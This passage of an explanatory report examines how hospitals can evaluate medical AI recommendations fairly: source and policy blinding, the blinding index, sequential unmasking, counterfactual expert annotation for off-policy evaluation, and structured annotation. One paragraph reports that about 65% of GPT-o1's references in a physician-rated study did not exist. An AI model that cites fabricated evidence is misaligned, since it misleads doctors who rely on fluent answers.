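To measure how much seeing a policy changes experts' evaluation of it, researchers would have to randomly assign some experts to see its recommendations and others not to. None of these studies did so, and perhaps no published experiment has. In the study of sepsis prescribing that appeared earlier, Nagendran and colleagues varied whether intensive-care doctors saw the AI Clinician's doses, but those doctors were choosing treatments, not evaluating the policy.

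## What does blinding remove, and when does it fail?

Blinding means keeping information from the people who make a judgement. A hospital that asks a doctor to review the septic patient's file could hide at least five things from her, and hiding each one guards against a different bias.

| What the reviewer doesn't see | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether a human or an AI chose a dose (source blinding) | Prejudice for or against AI |
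| The logged dose of 0.10 | Anchoring on what the bedside doctor did |
| The patient's death | Hindsight bias and outcome bias |
| Other reviewers' scores | Anchoring on colleagues' opinions |
| Which dose the policy under review recommends (policy blinding) | Anchoring on that dose, and automation bias |

Hiding one item from a reviewer doesn't prevent the others from biasing her. A reviewer who doesn't know that an AI proposed a dose of 0.20 can still anchor on that number. A reviewer who can't see the logged dose but knows that the patient died may still assume that the patient needed more of the drug.

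In evaluations of medical AI, "blinded" usually means only that the raters don't know the source of the output. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people rated the output of language models. Of these, 41 (29%) reported blinding the raters, 20 (14%) didn't blind them, and most of the rest didn't report either way.

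### Ten clinicians and three kinds of list

*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) reports a source-blinded review of an AI system that suggests diagnoses and orders (such as blood tests, scans and referrals) for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers trained a neural network, the general model, on the records of one American health system to predict what its clinicians would do. They then made a second version, the peer-recommended model, by training the network further on the decisions of 25 clinicians whom colleagues had named as especially good diagnosticians.

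Ten primary-care clinicians each received 80 past patient visits to review. For each visit, they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, which came at random from the general model, the peer-recommended model or the clinician who had seen the patient. They didn't know which source had produced the list. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything they thought was missing. The study's main measure was the total number of items marked or added.

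The researchers wanted to show that the models were about as good as the clinicians, so they set an equivalence margin of one disagreement per visit in advance. A model counted as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the clinicians lay entirely within one disagreement in either direction. Failing to find a difference wouldn't have shown equivalence, because a small study can easily miss one.

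| | General model | Peer-recommended model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra disagreements per visit, diagnoses (90% interval) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) |
| Extra disagreements per visit, orders (90% interval) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) |

Both models passed on diagnoses and failed on orders. But even on diagnoses, the reviewers objected slightly more to the models' choices than to the clinicians', since neither interval includes zero. The margin for passing was also generous. The median visit had only one disagreement about diagnoses, so a model could have drawn nearly twice as many disagreements as the clinicians and still passed.

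The length of the lists may also have revealed their source. Clinicians' lists had a median of four orders, the general model's had six and the peer-recommended model's had eight. After reading a few dozen lists, a reviewer might have begun to suspect that the long ones came from a computer. The article's main text reports no check of whether reviewers could guess the source. A longer list also contains more to object to, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the models also failed when the researchers measured disagreements as a share of the items.

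### Blind ratings against open ones

Every reviewer in that study was blind to the source, so we can't tell what difference the blinding made. Researchers have to compare blind ratings with ratings from reviewers who know the source to measure that difference.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes a small comparison of blind and open ratings. GPT-3, now a very old language model, answered 150 medical questions that people had posted on a health website and doctors had answered there. Six physicians rated answers without knowing the source, and three others rated answers knowing it. The blind group rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness, while the open group rated the AI's answers significantly lower on all three.

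The researchers conclude that experts are biased against AI when they know the source, but the blind and open groups differed in other ways. The researchers did not assign physicians to the groups at random. The three open raters had judged the AI's answers in an earlier stage of the project and rated the doctors' answers later. They therefore saw both answers to every question, while each blind physician saw only one. A weak answer may look worse to someone who has seen a better one. The very small p-values also overstate the certainty of the result, because the researchers treated the 150 questions as the sample. With only three open raters, one or two harsh ones could account for much of the gap.

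A newer comparison, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), found no effect of blinding. Five hospital physicians in Israel first put 25 real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and the medical search tool OpenEvidence, and rated the answers. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated the answers without knowing whether each came from one of those systems or from a human researcher. The median rating of the AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

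This doesn't show that blinding is unnecessary, because the stages also differed in other ways. They used different dilemmas. In the open stage, the physicians questioned the AI themselves, with up to ten questions per dilemma, while in the blind stage they received finished answers that somebody else had obtained. If physicians prefer answers they obtained themselves but mark down answers they know came from an AI, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers also calculated that 25 paired evaluations would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a point, if ratings varied by about one point. In the experiment described earlier, the AI label lowered psychiatrists' ratings of good recommendations by roughly half a point, so this study could have missed a somewhat smaller effect.

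The experiments that labeled the same advice as coming from an AI or a human are better evidence that knowing the source can matter, because they assigned the labels at random. But they compared one label with the other, and a blinded rater sees neither. A direct test would randomly assign physicians to rate the same answers with the true source shown or hidden. With enough physicians, this would show whether blinding changes the ratings, and whether it raises the AI's or lowers the humans'.

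### Raters who knew anyway

Researchers can remove every explicit sign of an answer's source and still fail to hide it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared physicians' answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5 on 70 questions about drug treatment. The questions, nearly all from doctors, had reached an advice centre at a German hospital in 2023. The researchers deleted giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence", put the two answers to each question in random order and labelled them A and B. Three medical raters then judged both answers.

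One rater identified 69 of the 70 AI answers, and the other two identified all 70. ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77, so length alone was a strong clue. Showing the answers in pairs also made guessing easier, because a rater who recognised one answer knew the source of the other.

The raters preferred the physician's answer in 97% to 100% of cases. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were in effect not blind, that this may have led to confirmation bias, and that the raters also co-wrote the paper. The raters' level of agreement is another reason for doubt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.94 on which answer was better but only 0.49 on which answers contained factual errors. They may have preferred the physicians' answers for good reasons other than errors, such as relevance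 to the patient, but the same pattern would appear if all three knew which answer was the AI's and expected it to be worse.

Even so, ChatGPT's answers probably were worse. One described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and another described an antibiotic ingredient as a sedative. This also makes the failure of the blinding harder to interpret, because a rater may recognise an AI by its mistakes. The poor quality of the answer could then explain both her low rating and her correct guess, without any prejudice.

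### Measuring whether blinding worked

Researchers can check the blinding by asking raters to guess the source and allowing them to say that they don't know. The statistician Heejung Bang devised a common way to summarise the guesses. For one arm of a study, such as all the answers that came from an AI, her index is:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

Suppose 100 raters each judge one AI answer. If 70 correctly guess that it came from an AI, 20 guess that it came from a human and 10 are unsure, the index is (70 − 20) / 100 = 0.5. An index of 1 means that everyone guessed right, −1 means that everyone guessed wrong, and random guessing would produce 0 on average. For the three raters in the German study, the index for the AI's answers would be 0.97, 1 and 1.

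*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used the index in a much larger study. Ten cardiologists reviewed 3,495 ultrasound examinations of the heart. Each came with a first estimate of the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pushed out with each beat. The estimate came at random from either an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound imaging. The cardiologists corrected it where they thought necessary and then guessed its source. They were right for 32.3% of examinations, wrong for 24.2% and unsure for the rest. The index was 0.075 in one arm and 0.088 in the other.

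When the cardiologists guessed whether an estimate came from the AI or a sonographer, they were right 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. That isn't enough to explain the trial's main result, that they made a substantial change (more than five percentage points) to 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025) describes a later trial of the same design, in which senior radiologists reviewed findings that either an AI or junior radiologists had made on newborns' brain scans. The senior radiologists identified the source correctly in 26.8% of cases and wrongly in 24.9%. The paper gives indices of 0.007 and −0.031, which can't both be right, because the overall counts give about +0.02. The minus sign is probably an error, but the blinding was good either way. However, the radiologists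 had to guess the source before making their diagnosis, which may have drawn their attention to it. He and colleagues asked afterwards, which is safer.

An index near zero is reassuring only if there are enough guesses. If 20 raters all guess and split evenly, the index is 0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.44. It takes nearly 100 independent guesses to narrow that to 0.2 in either direction. The cut-off for successful blinding is a convention. Many researchers accept anything between −0.2 and 0.2, and *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, uses that range. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, allows values up to 0.30, so blinding would count as successful even if everyone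 guessed and 65% were right.

Researchers also need to look at both arms together. If raters think every answer came from a human, the index is 1 for the human answers and −1 for the AI's, although the raters can't tell them apart. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, a 2025 tutorial, puts the guesses in a table with a row for each arm and a column for each possible guess, which makes such a pattern obvious.

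Raters' beliefs about the source can affect their ratings even when those beliefs are wrong. The therapists who rated psychological advice, for example, mostly preferred whatever they thought an expert had written. Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, accepts that blinding can't eliminate bias from such beliefs. In her simulations of clinical trials, the bias was smallest when participants guessed at random or when most of them believed they had received the real treatment. She also found some evidence that partial blinding is better than none, so hiding the source from some reviewers may still help a hospital that can't hide it from all of them.

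He and colleagues' results show how hard it is to isolate the effect of those beliefs. When cardiologists were unsure of the source, they changed the AI's estimates by 1.85 percentage points on average and the sonographers' by 3.56. When they thought the source was an AI, they changed the AI's estimates by 3.64 points and the sonographers' by 3.82, so the AI's advantage almost disappeared. Suspicion may have made them treat the AI's work more harshly. But they guessed the source after they had finished, so having to correct an estimate heavily may instead have led them to guess that it came from an AI.

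### Making the answers look alike

If length and style give the source away, researchers can try to match them. *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026) compared seven language models with five physicians on heart emergencies. A cardiologist removed disclaimers and conversational filler from the models' answers without changing the medical content. The researchers also told the 30 evaluators that they were comparing twelve trainee doctors, and didn't mention AI. If the evaluators believed this, they had no reason to look for the AI's answers. This deception would be hard to repeat with people who had heard of the study.

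Ben Shitrit and colleagues likewise gave all their blind answers a similar layout, length and style. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the AI's and doctors' answers already had similar word counts, and lay people who tried to tell them apart were right only about half the time. Experts might have done better, because they can also recognise what a doctor would be unlikely to recommend.

Matching can remove real differences between answers. A longer answer may cover a dangerous interaction that the shorter one leaves out, or it may bury the useful sentence under three paragraphs of caution. Both matter to a doctor with a patient waiting. If an editor cuts the AI's answer to the length of the physician's, the panel is no longer rating the answer a doctor would see.

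He and colleagues faced this problem with their heart scans. Clinical guidelines recommend measuring several heartbeats, but people rarely have time to do so. The AI could measure every heartbeat in a recording, but the researchers showed the cardiologists its tracing of only one, so that its work would look like a sonographer's. This made the comparison fair, but it may have understated what the AI could do.

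In Streiffer and colleagues' study, matching the lists by cutting each to four orders would have made it harder for reviewers to guess the source. But it would also have kept them from objecting to extra orders, which could have hidden a fault in the models, since they may order too many tests.

Whether to match depends on what the hospital wants to know. If it wants to know whether the AI's medical content is sound, the hospital should remove anything that doesn't bear on that content. To find out whether the product is useful, it has to show reviewers the real output, even if they recognise it. The hospital could do both, in that order, and keep the two sets of ratings separate.

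Hiding that an AI recommended a dose is easier than hiding that it wrote a paragraph. If the AI recommends 0.187 and doctors prescribe in round numbers, the hospital can round the AI's dose to 0.19 or 0.20. But if no doctor would give the dose, the hospital can hide its source only by changing the recommendation. For example, when the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended a large dose of vasopressor for a patient recovering well from heart surgery, any intensive-care doctor might have guessed that the recommendation came from a machine.

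### Recording a judgement before the context

Some information is both useful and biasing. For instance, if the hospital permanently hides the logged dose, the reviewer loses a clue about what the bedside doctor saw.

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which researchers gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints the examiners had judged before, but this time told them that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, but a later review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

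A confession is evidence of guilt but not of whether two prints match, though some examiners say such context makes them more accurate. If the confession influences an examiner's conclusion, a court that hears about it separately will count it twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's model of what happens when irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. He found that this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

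The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that controls when the examiner sees each piece of information. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the examiner studies only the crime-scene print and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. She may then revise her first analysis within limits, but must document every change. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that also ranks the remaining information, so that she starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

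The order matters because an examiner who looks at the suspect's print first may start to "find" its features in a smudged print from the scene. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls this circular reasoning and links it to the FBI's error in matching a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The FBI's laboratory afterwards put more emphasis on working in a fixed order.

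A hospital could adapt the procedure to the septic patient. The reviewer would first see only what the bedside doctor could have known at the time, and would write down a dose and her reasons. Next, she would rate the dose of 0.20 without being told where it came from. Finally, she would see the logged dose and the outcome, and could revise her rating if she gave a reason. The hospital would keep both ratings. If she lowers her rating because the bedside doctor had noted an irregular heartbeat, the context has helped. If she raises it and can give no reason except that the patient died, the hospital should probably rely on her first rating.

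The drawback is that once she has written down 0.12, she has an answer of her own to defend. The mental-health professionals described earlier trusted an AI's recommendation more when it matched a diagnosis they had already made. Her rating of 0.20 may therefore depend partly on how far 0.20 is from 0.12, though the hospital would have both numbers and could look for that pattern. The forensic experiments are good evidence that context sways experts, but they don't show that this sequence would improve ratings of an AI. Testing that would require a separate trial.

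### What blinding can't reach

Hiding the source does not stop the recommendation itself from influencing the expert. In the heart trial, the cardiologists' final figures differed by about 3 percentage points on average from the first estimates they had been shown, but by 6 or 7 points from the figures cardiologists had reported for the same scans at the original examination. He et al. attribute the closer match to anchoring on the first estimate. Some of it may be reasonable deference to a competent colleague or machine, but either way the cardiologists moved towards a number without knowing its source.

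Blinding also does not make raters check what they read. Ben Shitrit and colleagues looked up the references in the answers that their physicians had rated. About 65% of GPT-o1's references did not exist, while all of OpenEvidence's did, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. The physicians apparently judged the answers by how well they read, and a system can write fluently even when it invents its evidence.

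The most serious limit of blinding is that raters still share the habits of their profession. Streiffer and colleagues trained their models to predict what clinicians would do, not what was correct, and then asked other clinicians whether they agreed. The researchers acknowledge that this measures agreement with clinicians' judgement, not diagnostic accuracy, and that doctors often fail to recognise delirium, heart failure and depression in older patients. The models may therefore have learned to overlook the same cases as the reviewers. As explained earlier, raters who miss the same cases mark a system down for catching them, and they would do so even if they believed that every list came from a respected colleague.

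## Can experts help to evaluate a policy without seeing it?

A hospital can keep a reviewer from anchoring on a recommendation by hiding it. Under policy blinding, the reviewer of the septic patient's file never learns that the policy would have given a dose of 0.20. She can't say whether she agrees with a dose she hasn't seen, so the hospital asks her what would probably have happened to this patient on each of several doses. A statistician then combines her answers with the policy's choices to estimate how good the policy is.

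Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, developed a way for experts to help evaluate a policy without seeing it. The experts supply counterfactual annotations for the actions that doctors did not take, and the hospital uses the recorded outcomes for the actions that doctors took. Tang and Wiens see this as a step between analysing old records and trying a policy on patients, and recommend it only for policies that have passed every check on past data.

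If each patient needs only one decision, the same annotations can help to evaluate any number of policies. A hospital could collect them before the developers finish the policy, when nobody could reveal its recommendations to the experts. However, blinded experts can't notice odd behaviour in the policy, which clinicians sometimes spot in an open review.

### Outcomes missing from the records

Tang and Wiens start from importance sampling, the weighting method described earlier. For a single decision, each patient contributes:

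(probability that the policy takes the recorded action / probability that doctors take it) × recorded outcome

The average over all patients is the policy's estimated value. Suppose doctors give 0.20 to one in five patients like ours, and the policy always gives it. Each patient who received 0.20 then has a weight of five to make up for the four who didn't, whose weight is zero.

If doctors never give 0.20, the data include no patients to count five times, so the method in effect scores the policy's choice as zero, however well patients would have done on it. An expert's estimate of how they would have done could fill the gap.

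### Why an estimate is not a new patient

Tang and Wiens show that adding an annotation to the records as another patient, which is the obvious way to use it, can give the wrong answer even if the expert is right. In their example, two kinds of patient are equally common. One kind always has an outcome of 1 and the other always has an outcome of 0, whatever the treatment, so every policy is worth 0.5.

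The records contain one patient of each kind, and both received treatment A. An expert correctly estimates that the first patient would also have had an outcome of 1 on treatment B. Nobody annotates the second patient. The hospital wants to evaluate a policy that gives B to the first kind of patient and A to the second.

If the annotation becomes a third patient, the data contain two patients of the first kind, one on A and one on B. Each treatment then has a probability of 0.5 for that kind of patient, and importance sampling gives:

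(0/0.5 × 1 + 1/0.5 × 1 + 1/1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3

The estimate is too high because the patient who did well now appears twice, so it looks as if two-thirds of patients are the kind who do well.

Tang and Wiens avoid this by giving each patient a total weight of 1, split between the recorded outcome and the annotations. In the example, the first patient contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so the average is the correct 0.5.

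If experts annotate every action that the doctor did not take, and all actions get equal weight, the probabilities of the doctors' choices cancel out. What remains for each patient is:

value = (policy's probability of the recorded action × recorded outcome) + (policy's probability of each other action × its annotation, summed over those actions)

Suppose the septic patient could have received only 0.10 or 0.20. She died on 0.10, so the recorded outcome is 0. The reviewer thinks she would have had a 50% chance of surviving on 0.20. A policy that gives 0.10 with probability 0.3 and 0.20 with probability 0.7 scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for this patient. The hospital averages these scores over all its patients.

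If the annotations are right on average, this estimate is too. If they also vary no more than real outcomes do, it is at least as precise as importance sampling.

### How anchoring gets back in

A reviewer who can't see the policy's dose may still see the logged dose and its result, and either could pull her estimates for the other doses. Tang and Wiens derive a formula for the bias that imperfect annotations cause. With equal weights, it simplifies to the following sum over all actions, averaged over patients:

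bias = policy's probability of the action × (1 − doctors' probability of the action) × average error of its annotations

An expert's error therefore matters most for actions that the policy often takes and doctors rarely take. If doctors take an action 90% of the time, the recorded outcomes reduce the error to a tenth of its size, but if they never take it, the estimate includes the whole error.

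Suppose doctors always choose the first of two actions, and 60% of their patients survive. The second action would have saved 80%. An expert who has seen the recorded survival rate is pulled halfway towards it and estimates 70% for the second action. A policy that always takes the second action is then also valued at 70%, so its advantage over current practice appears to be 10 percentage points instead of 20. The evaluation misses half of the advantage even though the expert knew nothing about the policy.

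Recorded outcomes for the second action would help less than one might expect. If doctors chose it for 20% of patients, the estimate would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.72, but current practice would now be worth 0.64, so the policy's advantage would still appear to be half its true size, 0.08 instead of 0.16. In this simple model, an expert who is always pulled halfway towards the recorded result makes the gap between any policy and current practice look half as large as it is. A harmful policy would look only half as harmful, which could matter more than underrating a good one.

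Knowing that the septic patient died on 0.10 could also have the opposite effect and make the reviewer too optimistic about 0.20. The hospital can prevent both errors by hiding the result, which she doesn't need for her estimates.

The hospital can also hide the logged dose by asking the expert about every dose without saying which one the patient received. It could then compare her estimates for the doses that patients did receive with what happened. This would show how accurate she is about those doses, but not about doses that doctors never give.

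Mistaken beliefs that experts share from their training can bias annotations too, and policy blinding can't prevent that.

### Results from simulated patients

Tang and Wiens tested the method in a computer simulation of sepsis. They generated 50 sets of records, each covering 1,000 simulated patients. The simulated doctors usually chose the best treatment and sometimes chose at random. Tang and Wiens estimated the value of various policies and compared the estimates with the true values, which they could calculate with the simulator. Outcomes ran from −1 to 1. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical error, and how often the estimates would have misled someone deciding whether a policy was at least as good as current practice.

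| Annotations | RMSE | Worse policies wrongly passed | Good policies wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 33.7% | 15.9% |
| Ideal, but added as new patients | 0.128 | 11.6% | 78.1% |
| Ideal | 0.013 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Assuming current practice afterwards | 0.070 | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| The same, after a correction | 0.028 | 4.2% | 14.1% |

Without annotations, the estimates were only as precise as if they came from about 77 of the 1,000 patients, compared with 994 with ideal annotations.

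Adding a lot of random error to the annotations made little difference. But the error from anchoring is systematic. If every expert leans towards the recorded result, their errors don't cancel out, and asking more experts doesn't help.

The annotations in this study came from the simulator, not from humans, so the results show what the method could do with good annotations but not whether doctors can provide them. Tang and Wiens say that confirmation bias is "less likely (though still possible)" than when experts judge a policy's recommendations directly, because the experts don't need to see the policy. The argument is sensible, but they did not test it. They also left open how to word the question for experts, and the wording could affect the answers.

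### The doses that come next

Treating sepsis requires a series of decisions, and the effect of one dose depends on what follows. The ideal annotation for a dose of 0.20 is the patient's expected outcome if she receives 0.20 now and then the doses the target policy would choose. The reviewer can't estimate that without knowing the policy's later doses, so the hospital can't hide the policy. It would also need new annotations for every policy it evaluated. Tang and Wiens accept that such annotations may be impossible to obtain, because a clinician would have to imagine a whole series of treatments and their results.

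The hospital could instead ask what would happen if the patient received 0.20 now and ordinary care afterwards. A doctor can answer this without knowing the policy, but the answer leaves out the effects of the policy's later decisions. In the earlier example of a policy that gives 500 ml of fluid in every interval, the harm comes from the total, and annotations that assume ordinary care afterwards would miss most of it.

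In the simulation, annotations of this kind gave an RMSE of 0.070, and the error grew as the policy departed further from current practice. To correct the annotations, Tang and Wiens built a model of how patients respond to treatment from the simulated records and used it to estimate how much each annotation would change if the target policy were followed afterwards. This correction reduced the RMSE to 0.028 but also led to more good policies being wrongly rejected.

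The correction may work less well in a real hospital. It relies on the same records that were too sparse to evaluate the policy, and models built from real records can be badly wrong, as the one in the rebuilt AI Clinician was. The hospital could instead describe the later doses of several policies to the experts without saying which it was considering. But each policy would need its own set of annotations, and the experts might guess which one was new.

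### Correcting the expert with the records

Faulty annotations can be worse than none, as Mandyam, Tang and colleagues found in *CANDOR* (2024). They looked for a way to use annotations that would limit the damage, for problems in which each patient needs only one decision. They combined annotations with a doubly robust estimator, which first predicts outcomes and then uses the records to correct the predictions. Each patient contributes:

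predicted outcome under the policy + (policy's probability of the recorded action / doctors' probability of it) × (recorded outcome − predicted outcome for that action)

Annotations can be used in the prediction, the correction or both. Mandyam and colleagues proved that if they are used only in the prediction, the final estimate is right on average even when the annotations are biased. Using them in the correction, with or without the prediction, passes the experts' bias on to the estimate.

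In the anchoring example, suppose that doctors chose the second action for 20% of patients and that the model, like the expert, predicts 0.7 for it. The estimate starts at 0.7. Patients who had the second action did better than predicted, by 0.1 on average. They make up a fifth of all patients and each counts five times, so the correction adds 0.1 and the estimate reaches the true value of 0.8.

If no doctor ever chose the second action, the hospital has no data to correct the prediction, and the estimate stays at 0.7. The proof excludes this case by assuming that doctors sometimes take every action the policy might take. If doctors chose the second action for only 1% of patients, the estimate would still be right on average, but in a hospital with 1,000 patients it would depend on about ten people, each counted a hundred times. The method therefore protects best against anchoring when doctors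 have often taken the policy's actions, which is also when the hospital least needs the experts' predictions.

The proof also assumes that the researchers know how likely doctors were to take each action, but a hospital usually has to estimate these probabilities from its records. In simulations, biased annotations did much more damage than noisy ones, and the version that used the annotations only for prediction was the most robust.

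Mandyam and colleagues also tried it on real hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. They used the records of patients without kidney disease to estimate how well doctors' treatment of patients with kidney disease worked. OpenAI's o1, now an old language model, provided the annotations in place of clinicians. With 100 annotations, this version had the lowest error, and Tang and Wiens's estimator had the highest. That is encouraging, but the researchers checked the estimates against the results of patients with kidney disease, so some of the error may reflect differences between the two groups of patients rather than between their treatments.

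### Language models in place of experts

Asking doctors for thousands of estimates is expensive. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five language models to make the estimates instead, for decisions about how much potassium or sodium to give. Each model received a description of the patient before treatment and a passage from a medical reference work, and predicted the patient's blood level of potassium or sodium after a dose the patient had not received. A fixed formula scored the prediction 1 if the level was in the normal range, and lower the further it was outside.

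The models predicted only a laboratory result, not whether a dose was good, so the researchers could first check them on doses that patients had received. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.89 at predicting whether potassium would be low, normal or high, and between 0.74 and 0.81 for sodium. As with a human expert, success on these doses doesn't guarantee success on doses that patients didn't receive.

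The annotations helped most where the records were least informative. When the researchers used records of patients on low doses to evaluate the treatment of patients on high doses, annotations reduced the RMSE by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. There was little error to remove when they used women's records to evaluate the treatment of men, whose doses were nearly the same as the women's. The gains levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining two models did no better than using the best one alone.

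These were easy cases for a language model, because the body's response to potassium is fairly predictable and the score depended on one laboratory value. A septic patient's survival depends on much more. The researchers also didn't know the probabilities needed to correct the estimate with recorded outcomes, so they used an estimator without that correction. Any systematic error in the models' predictions could therefore carry over into the result. However, the descriptions covered only the time before treatment, so the models had no recorded result to anchor on. A hospital could give human experts the same kind of description.

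A language model may have biases of its own. Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, worked with a charity that helps homeless people apply for housing. Experts read a sample of caseworkers' notes and recorded how much progress each described. They found a major milestone in 4.6% of the notes, but an off-the-shelf language model found one in only about 1%. After the model was trained on the experts' labels, its figure was much closer to theirs.

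Chae and colleagues used the labelled notes and other records to estimate that housing would improve for 27.9% of clients, up from 22.5%, if each client were contacted more often. The experts' labels therefore helped to evaluate a policy, and the experts could label the notes without knowing what the policy was. But the experts only read what had happened to a client, so their labels weren't counterfactual annotations. Estimating what would have happened is much harder, and the study provides little evidence about how well doctors could do it.

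### Which questions are worth paying for?

Collecting a complete set of annotations quickly becomes impractical. For 1,000 patients with 13 decisions each and five possible doses, Tang and Wiens's equal-weight method would need 52,000 estimates. They suggest collecting some of them and training a model to predict the rest, which worked well in their simulation.

*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) calculates which annotations to buy on a limited budget. It uses the estimator from *CANDOR* that puts annotations only into the prediction, so biased annotations don't bias the final estimate but can make it less precise.

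Suppose 60% of patients survive on a certain dose, and doctors give it to one in ten patients. An expert's estimates for that dose are ten percentage points too low on average and vary as much as real outcomes do. According to Xiang and colleagues' formulas, if the records include only five patients who received the dose, every estimate she adds makes the evaluation more precise. (This ignores her estimates for other doses.) If the records include 50 such patients, the benefit peaks at about 14 estimates, and more than about 38 make the evaluation worse than it would be without her. Paying an anchored expert can therefore be well worthwhile for a rare dose, but her estimates can make the evaluation of a common dose worse.

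Using several kinds of annotator can help if their errors run in opposite directions, but doctors who all lean towards the recorded result don't offer that benefit. In tests with fixed budgets, Xiang and colleagues' method for choosing annotations reduced mean squared error by about 21% on synthetic clinical data and 11% on educational data annotated by language models, or only about 11% and 6% in terms of root mean squared error. Xiang and colleagues leave experiments with human annotators in fully real settings to future work.

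Saving money on annotations also makes it harder to keep the policy hidden. In Xiang and colleagues' calculation, annotations are most useful for actions that the policy often takes and doctors rarely take, and useless for actions the policy never takes. If the policy always gives one dose to each kind of patient, the cheapest plan is to ask experts only about that dose. A reviewer who is repeatedly asked about unusually high doses will soon guess what the policy recommends. To prevent this, the hospital has to ask about other doses as well, although the answers add nothing to the estimate. With five possible doses, asking about all of them would cost five times as much as asking only about the policy's.

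## What does structured annotation improve?

A reviewer who can't see the dose the AI recommended can still be careless or prejudiced if the hospital asks only for her overall impression. Structured annotation replaces that impression with a set of small judgements against defined criteria. Hospitals can use this method whether or not they hide the AI's recommendation.

### The parts of a protocol

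For the septic patient, the hospital would first define its criteria. It might ask whether a dose of 0.20 would raise her blood pressure enough and whether it would endanger her heart, rather than whether the dose is reasonable. Specific questions leave less room for a general opinion of AI to influence the answers, which may be why the AI label affected psychiatrists' ratings of accuracy less than their ratings of usefulness.

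The hospital would also divide the work into small units, such as one dose or one of the AI's stated reasons. This could weaken confirmation bias, because a reviewer who thinks AI systems overdose patients must record a judgement about the lactate as well as the heart. But small units can hide harm that builds up over many doses, as in the earlier example of fluids.

A codebook gives every reviewer the same written definitions and examples, so that doctors mean the same thing by "acceptable". But it can also introduce bias. If all its examples of good doses are close to 0.10, reviewers may anchor on that value, and 0.20 will look odd to them.

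Reviewers should work independently, because anyone who hears a senior colleague's score first may anchor on it. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on language models, recommends that experts annotate alone before any discussion, then reconcile only selected items.

Finally, the hospital should decide in advance how to combine the scores, so that nobody can pick the rule that favours the conclusion they wanted. The choice matters a good deal. If one objection is enough to fail a six-sentence answer, and a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of correct sentences, she will fail about 11% of faultless answers.

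All this is reasoning about what ought to help. Researchers have tested little of it directly.

### Whole answers or single sentences

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the size of the unit being rated. They took 100 questions from users of a health app, each already answered by doctors, and added answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both now old models. Six physicians hired through a freelance website rated the 300 answers, with three assigned to each answer.

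The physicians judged whether an answer agreed with current medical knowledge (correctness), whether it addressed the question (relevance) and whether it mentioned risks. They rated whole answers in some batches and up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer in others. Both tasks used a codebook, so the experiment compared two structured methods and can't measure what structure adds to an ordinary opinion.

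| | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

The researchers also combined the sentence ratings into a verdict on each answer, rating it incorrect if any sentence was incorrect and relevant if any sentence was relevant. Agreement on these verdicts was 0.88 for correctness and 0.29 for relevance, close to the figures in the table. Agreement on risks was only 0.27, so most of the apparent gain for risks depended on how the researchers calculated agreement.

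Much of the extra time may be avoidable. Scores based on three sentences correlated strongly with scores based on six, and would take about half as long to collect.

### Why the two criteria moved in opposite directions

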